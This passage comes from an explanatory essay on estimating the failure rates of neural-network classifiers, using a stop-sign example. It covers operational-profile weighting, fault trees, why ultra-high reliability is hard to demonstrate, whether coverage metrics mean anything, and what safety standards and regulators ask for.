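where Op(x) is the probability density of x under the operational profile, and I(x) is 1 if the network misclassifies x and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody can check every x, so the method divides the input space into small cells and adds up their contributions:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

Here Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong. For the first sign classifier, snowy signs contribute 0.02 × 0.30 and all others contribute nothing. In a town where snow hides 20 per cent of the stop signs, the same network would have a failure rate of 6 per cent.

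The estimate takes five steps:

1. Make the cells so small that each should contain only one true label, judging by the closest pair of differently labelled examples.
2. Estimate each Opᵢ from collected data, by replacing every data point with a small smooth hump and adding up the humps.
3. Give each cell a label. If it contains labelled data, use their label. If their labels conflict, count the whole cell as a failure. If the cell is empty, run the network on random inputs from it and treat the most common answer as correct.
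4. Run the network on random inputs from the cell to estimate λᵢ.
5. Multiply each λᵢ by its Opᵢ, add up the results, and combine the uncertainties.

In a cell that contains labelled data, this is a weighted form of the robustness oracle that compares the network's answers with the true label.

#### What the experiments found

Zhao and colleagues tried the method on three sets of points in a square and on two image collections. The first set came from a Siemens Mobility challenge, and they divided its square into 62,500 cells.

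| Data | Error on the test set | Average over cells, unweighted | Estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

The weights raise the estimate in the first row because the network's errors cluster near the border between the classes, where inputs are also common. On MNIST, the weights cut the estimate to about a third of the unweighted average.

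The first three estimates look too low. Zhao and colleagues attribute these low values to the networks' robustness. But the method assumes that the data represent actual use, and if the test set does too, the network's error on it directly estimates λ. For the sparse points, that error is almost ten times the method's figure. The method's treatment of empty cells may explain the gap. If the network is consistently wrong throughout an empty cell, the method takes the network's answer as the correct label and scores the cell as perfect. The gap is much smaller for the dense points, which fits this explanation, although chance variation in the test sets could also contribute.

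The published confidence bounds should also be read with care. For the Siemens points, the paper lists a mean of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5 per cent upper bound of 0.004899. Its formula, the mean plus 1.96 times the square root of the variance, gives about 0.0088. The published bound matches the formula only if the listed variance is actually a standard deviation.

Images have far too many cells to test, so Zhao and colleagues compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers and tested only the most probable cells of the compressed space. Dong and colleagues instead pick collected images at random, test the neighbourhood of each, and weight the results by the estimated density of similar images. This seems to count frequency twice. Suppose that 90 per cent of inputs are of a common kind and 10 per cent of a rare kind, and that the common kind is nine times as dense. A random sample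 of collected images already contains the two kinds in the right proportions. Weighting by density as well reduces the rare kind's share from 10 per cent to

(0.1 × 1) / (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 1.2 per cent.

If the network failed on 20 per cent of the rare inputs and on no others, the estimated failure rate would be 0.24 per cent, but the true rate would be 2 per cent.

Dong and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot that detects five kinds of traffic sign. Training the robot's network against attacks lowered its average precision on ordinary pictures from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that such a large loss can make a network less reliable overall, even though it resists small changes better.

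#### The stated assumptions

Both papers state their assumptions openly. Dong and colleagues list seven:

- There is a distance within which true labels stay the same, and the existing data are enough to estimate it.
- The collected data represent the operational profile.
- All inputs in a sufficiently small cell share one true label.
- The network does better than random guessing in every cell.
- Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.
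- The estimates for different cells are independent of one another.
- For images, the main uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of the neighbourhoods.

They accept that the second assumption often fails, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of examples for every class, even when some classes are rare in use. They also call the fourth a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions. A safety assessment most needs to find those regions, and the paper suggests paying people to label inputs there. The first and third are the oracle's usual assumption about labels. The fifth replaces rain, glare and blur with uniform random noise.

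The profile is also hard to establish. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that autonomous vehicles need probabilities for the situations they will meet, not just a list of possible scenarios. It illustrates the effect of the profile with GPT-4o, a language model that scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 per cent on another. In a simple weighted average, reliability would be 84 per cent for a user with 80 per cent of their questions from the first set, and 62 per cent for a user with 20 per cent from that set.

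*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) treats the profile as uncertain. It uses a log of past use to set a range for how often each kind of input occurs, and then uses that range in calculating the final claim. If we knew from the log only that snow hides between 1 and 4 per cent of stop signs, the first classifier's failure rate would be between 0.3 and 1.2 per cent.

### From a wrong answer to an accident

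Whether a failure rate of 0.6 per cent is acceptable depends on the rest of the car. To decide, engineers often use a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the component failures that could cause it. If any one of several rare failures is enough to cause the accident, its probability is roughly the sum of their probabilities. If all of them must happen together, and they are independent, the probabilities are multiplied instead.

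Suppose that the car also has a map of stop signs and brakes if either the map or the classifier reports one. The map omits 1 sign in 20, and another vehicle is crossing on 1 occasion in 100. The developer wants the car to drive into the path of another vehicle at no more than 1 in 10 million stop signs. The classifier may then misread at most

10⁻⁷ / (0.05 × 0.01) = 2 × 10⁻⁴,

or 2 stop signs in 10,000. The first classifier misreads 60 in 10,000, which is 30 times too many.

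This calculation assumes that the classifier's errors are independent of gaps in the map. But a temporary sign at roadworks is likely to be missing from the map and may also look unusual. If all the classifier's errors fell on unmapped signs, a network that met the target of 2 in 10,000 would still cause a dangerous event at 2 in a million stop signs, 20 times the limit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe the same problem in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, for programs that separate teams write as backups for one another. When one program fails on an input, the input is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too. Voting over many video frames has the same weakness, because snow on a sign appears in every frame.

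Dong and colleagues show how to find the branches of such a tree, taking as their example a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables. A team of experts considers each item of data that passes between components and asks what would happen if it were late, missing or wrong. A wrong label from the vehicle's classifier could lead to erratic navigation, an unsafe distance from a pipe, or a collision. The proposed safeguards include acoustic guidance and keeping the maximum safe distance when the classifier is uncertain.

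The tree still needs a target for the accident at the top, and principles for setting it differ. In British practice, risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Dong and colleagues think average human performance is a promising benchmark for many systems that use machine learning. For their underwater vehicle, the benchmark would be the performance of human divers or remote operators, but they found that historical data on how often these people fail may not exist.

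### Very low failure rates

Ordinary testing can support a target of 2 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. According to the sampling formula in the previous section, this would take about 15,000 independent stop signs from the road, all read correctly. People would have to label almost all of them, because so few new photographs are within range of a reference.

Some systems have much stricter targets. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

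Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. If failures occur at a constant rate, the average time to a failure is

−10 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours,

or about 1.14 million years. Ten copies running side by side would take about 114,000 years to produce their first failure on average, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. A single failure is also too little evidence for a precise estimate, so a real test would have to last longer.

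A flight control system that receives ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in ten hours, so the same target requires a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Systems that receive fewer inputs take less time to test, provided the tester can run them faster than real time. At a tenth of a second per test, Butler and Finelli's formula gives a test time of 31.7 years for a system that receives one input an hour and 1.32 years for a system that receives one a day.

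Finding and fixing bugs does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from failure data collected as programmers fixed bugs one by one in six programs. They estimated that one program would have needed 23 fixes to reach the target, and that finding the last bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

#### How much a clean record shows

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a perfect record. If the observer starts with no information about the failure rate, the probability that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours is

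t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has a one in two chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running another million. An even chance of surviving another 10⁹ hours would require 10⁹ hours without failure first. An observer can make a stronger claim only by starting with a stronger belief. For example, an observer who wants to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that the system has an even chance of surviving a million more must essentially believe this before testing begins.

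A developer's past record could justify only a little of that belief. If all n products of a method have succeeded, and the observer began with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successful sign classifiers, that is 6/7, or about 86 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault of any size. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so the tests that the old network passed provide little evidence about the new one.

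They also found that combining several kinds of evidence helped, but not enough to close the gap. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini corrected the common belief that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. Cheaper computing had already moved it by letting testers simulate far more hours of operation. As the number of tests grows, though, Littlewood and Strigini expect other doubts to matter more, including whether the test oracle is trustworthy.

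For a distance-based oracle this is a serious limit. Suppose the oracle detects a share d of the network's failures. If n independent tests drawn from the operational profile all pass, then with 95 per cent confidence the failure rate is below about

3 / (d × n).

A billion passes with a perfect oracle would show a failure rate below 3 in a billion. If the oracle missed half of all failures, the bound would double, which is tolerable. But if it missed every failure of one kind, such as failures on signs whose meaning had changed within the distance threshold, no number of tests would bound the rate of such failures.

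### Coverage as grounds for confidence

Supporters of coverage testing hope, more modestly, to gain confidence in a network from tests that exercise it thoroughly, without estimating its failure rate. The idea comes from aviation, where guidance for the most critical software calls for modified condition/decision coverage. If a program brakes when there is a stop sign and the car is moving, the tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. Sun and colleagues modelled their sign-sign coverage on this rule, with neurons in place of conditions and decisions.

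They consider a network robust if its tests reach high coverage and few of them are adversarial examples. They also plot how far those examples lie from the original images, since a network that fails only after larger changes is harder to fool. They expect these results to help developers compare networks and to contribute to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

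Some evidence supports using the tests to compare networks. Sun and colleagues tested large and small networks, and a separate attack ranked them in the same order. Coverage itself has been a poorer indicator of robustness. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) measured both across a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation, between −0.16 and −0.29, with the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest change that makes a network err. No other coverage measure correlated significantly with robustness on MNIST, and only one did on CIFAR-10, weakly.

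This experiment does not refute the argument by Sun and colleagues, who combine coverage with the share of failing tests. But if coverage provides little information about robustness, their argument depends mostly on the share of failing tests, which varies heavily with the test generator.

Other studies tested whether coverage helps to find or repair faults. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) summarises several of them. In one, the number of natural images that a network misclassified did not correlate with the coverage those images achieved. Another found that retraining to raise coverage did not necessarily make a network more robust. In a third, by Harel-Canada and colleagues, the search found fewer test inputs when it took neuron coverage into account.

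*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that methods that follow the network's gradient found more defects than coverage-driven methods and improved robustness more. But retraining on gradient-based examples did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven methods had found. Coverage may therefore be useful for finding a different kind of fault, even if a high score is poor evidence that few faults remain. A 2025 survey by Guo and colleagues still lists the relation between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

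Critics also question whether small changes to an image are the right thing to test. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, argue that developers are likely to waste their test budgets on adversarial examples that a system will rarely or never meet. They propose searching for the ones with a relatively high chance of occurring in use. This would suit the sign classifier, because fixing its errors under snow would prevent more accidents than fixing its errors on any number of artificial pixel patterns. But this search, like any search for failures, does not measure how often the system fails unless the tester weights the results to correct for the search.

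### What standards and regulators ask

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level. The standard also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Like many standards, it lists good practices for each level of risk. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that its users still could not agree on what following those practices proves about a finished system.

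Newer documents deal with machine learning directly. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the closest to robustness oracles, as it explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that a neural network is robust. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It addresses risk at the level of the whole vehicle and calls for an assurance argument that draws on evidence about data, design and testing. The many objectives that EASA, the European aviation safety agency, sets for applicants in its 2024 guidance include defining the conditions in which a machine-learning component will operate and verifying that it is stable and robust across them.

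Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the threats that developers must address where appropriate, but it gives no norm, threshold or acceptable failure rate. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to supply technical detail in harmonised standards. The article would not apply directly to the sign classifier, because the Act leaves cars to the EU's separate rules on vehicle approval.

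Passing distance-based tests is not sufficient evidence that a system is safe under any of these documents. A developer can use the tests to support a claim about robustness, but has to justify the references, norm and threshold chosen, and needs other evidence for the rest of the safety case.
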